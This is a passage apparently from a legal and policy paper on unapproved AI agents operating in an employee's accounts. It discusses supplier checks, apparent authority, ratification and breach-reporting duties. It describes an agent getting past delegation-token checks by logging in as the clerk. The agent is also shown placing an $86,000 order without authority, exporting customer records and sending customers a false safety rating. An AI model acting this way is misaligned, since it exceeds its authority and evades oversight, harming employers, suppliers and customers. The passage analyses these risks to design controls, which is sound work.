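Checks by outsiders have a similar gap. A website that follows South and colleagues' proposal can demand a delegation token from anything that identifies itself as an AI agent, but the clerk's agent can log in with the clerk's password and look like the clerk. AP2 requires a mandate when a shopping agent buys something, but it relies on existing security when a person uses a trusted screen to buy directly from an ordinary online shop. An AI agent that operates the clerk's browser could go through that ordinary checkout. If the agent e-mails an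 order and the supplier sends an invoice, there is no checkout.

Suppliers often can't recognize an unregistered AI agent, so they would have to refuse any order above a certain amount that lacked proof of authority from the company, whether a person or software had written it. Blackburn and colleagues' design allows for this because it applies the same controls to a payment by a finance director as to one by an AI agent. The clerk's account alone would also have to be insufficient to obtain the proof. Otherwise the AI agent could request it, approve it and attach it to the order.

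Suppliers have little reason to do this on their own. A supplier that turns away a regular customer's order may lose the sale to a competitor that doesn't ask questions, and the law of apparent authority already protects suppliers when past dealings make an order look normal. A large buyer could require the check in its contracts, for example by providing that no order above $10,000 is valid without a code from its purchasing system. A supplier that shipped $86,000 of parts without a code would then have a weak claim for the price. The buyer would also have to follow the rule, because suppliers will learn to ignore it if the buyer regularly pays for orders without codes.

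Refusing by default is easier inside the company, because the company doesn't need anyone else's cooperation. Its mail system can reject unapproved apps, and its customer database can reject bulk exports from accounts that don't need them. These two measures would protect the 3,000 customers better than any scheme for verifying purchases.

The false safety rating is harder to stop, since a customer who reads an e-mail doesn't check the sender's authority. The company could publish its ratings in one place and tell customers to rely only on those. It could then argue more strongly that trusting the clerk's message was unreasonable, but the notice would not help much if the customer had never seen it.

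### When monitoring creates knowledge

When a company looks for unapproved AI agents and finds one, what it learns can count against it. If the clerk's manager sees the software placing orders and does nothing, the clerk may gain implied authority to keep using it. A manager who knows the terms of the $86,000 order and keeps the parts has probably ratified it. Discovering that customer records have left the company can start the 72-hour period for reporting a breach. If the clerk's AI agent misleads a customer a month after a security scan found it, the customer has a much stronger claim that the company supervised its systems carelessly.

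Choosing not to look for unapproved agents is a poor strategy in most respects. It gives a company some protection in contract cases, because ratification generally depends on what the company actually knew, and a company can't tolerate a practice it hasn't noticed. But the Italian authority penalized Intesa Sanpaolo for failing to detect an employee's searches, and the French authority rejected Optimove's argument that it did not know about its employees' copy. Under the American health privacy rules, the period for correcting a violation can start when the organization would have known of it with reasonable diligence. Not looking also leaves the software running, so the harm may grow.

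The greater danger is that a company collects alerts and doesn't act on them. IMDA notes that AI agents work at machine speed and produce so many records that organizations struggle to find the important ones. If an alert about the clerk's mailbox goes unread among 10,000 others, a supplier would have trouble proving that the company knew about the order and accepted it, but a customer or regulator could more easily argue that the company failed to act on a warning it had.

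The company can reduce this risk by monitoring only what someone has time to review and letting that person act on what they find. The IT technician who finds an AI agent in the clerk's account should be able to suspend its access immediately and tell the purchasing manager the same day. The manager can then read the sent mail and contact any supplier that has received an unauthorized order. If a supplier plans to start cutting $86,000 of parts on Thursday, the manager needs to know before then.
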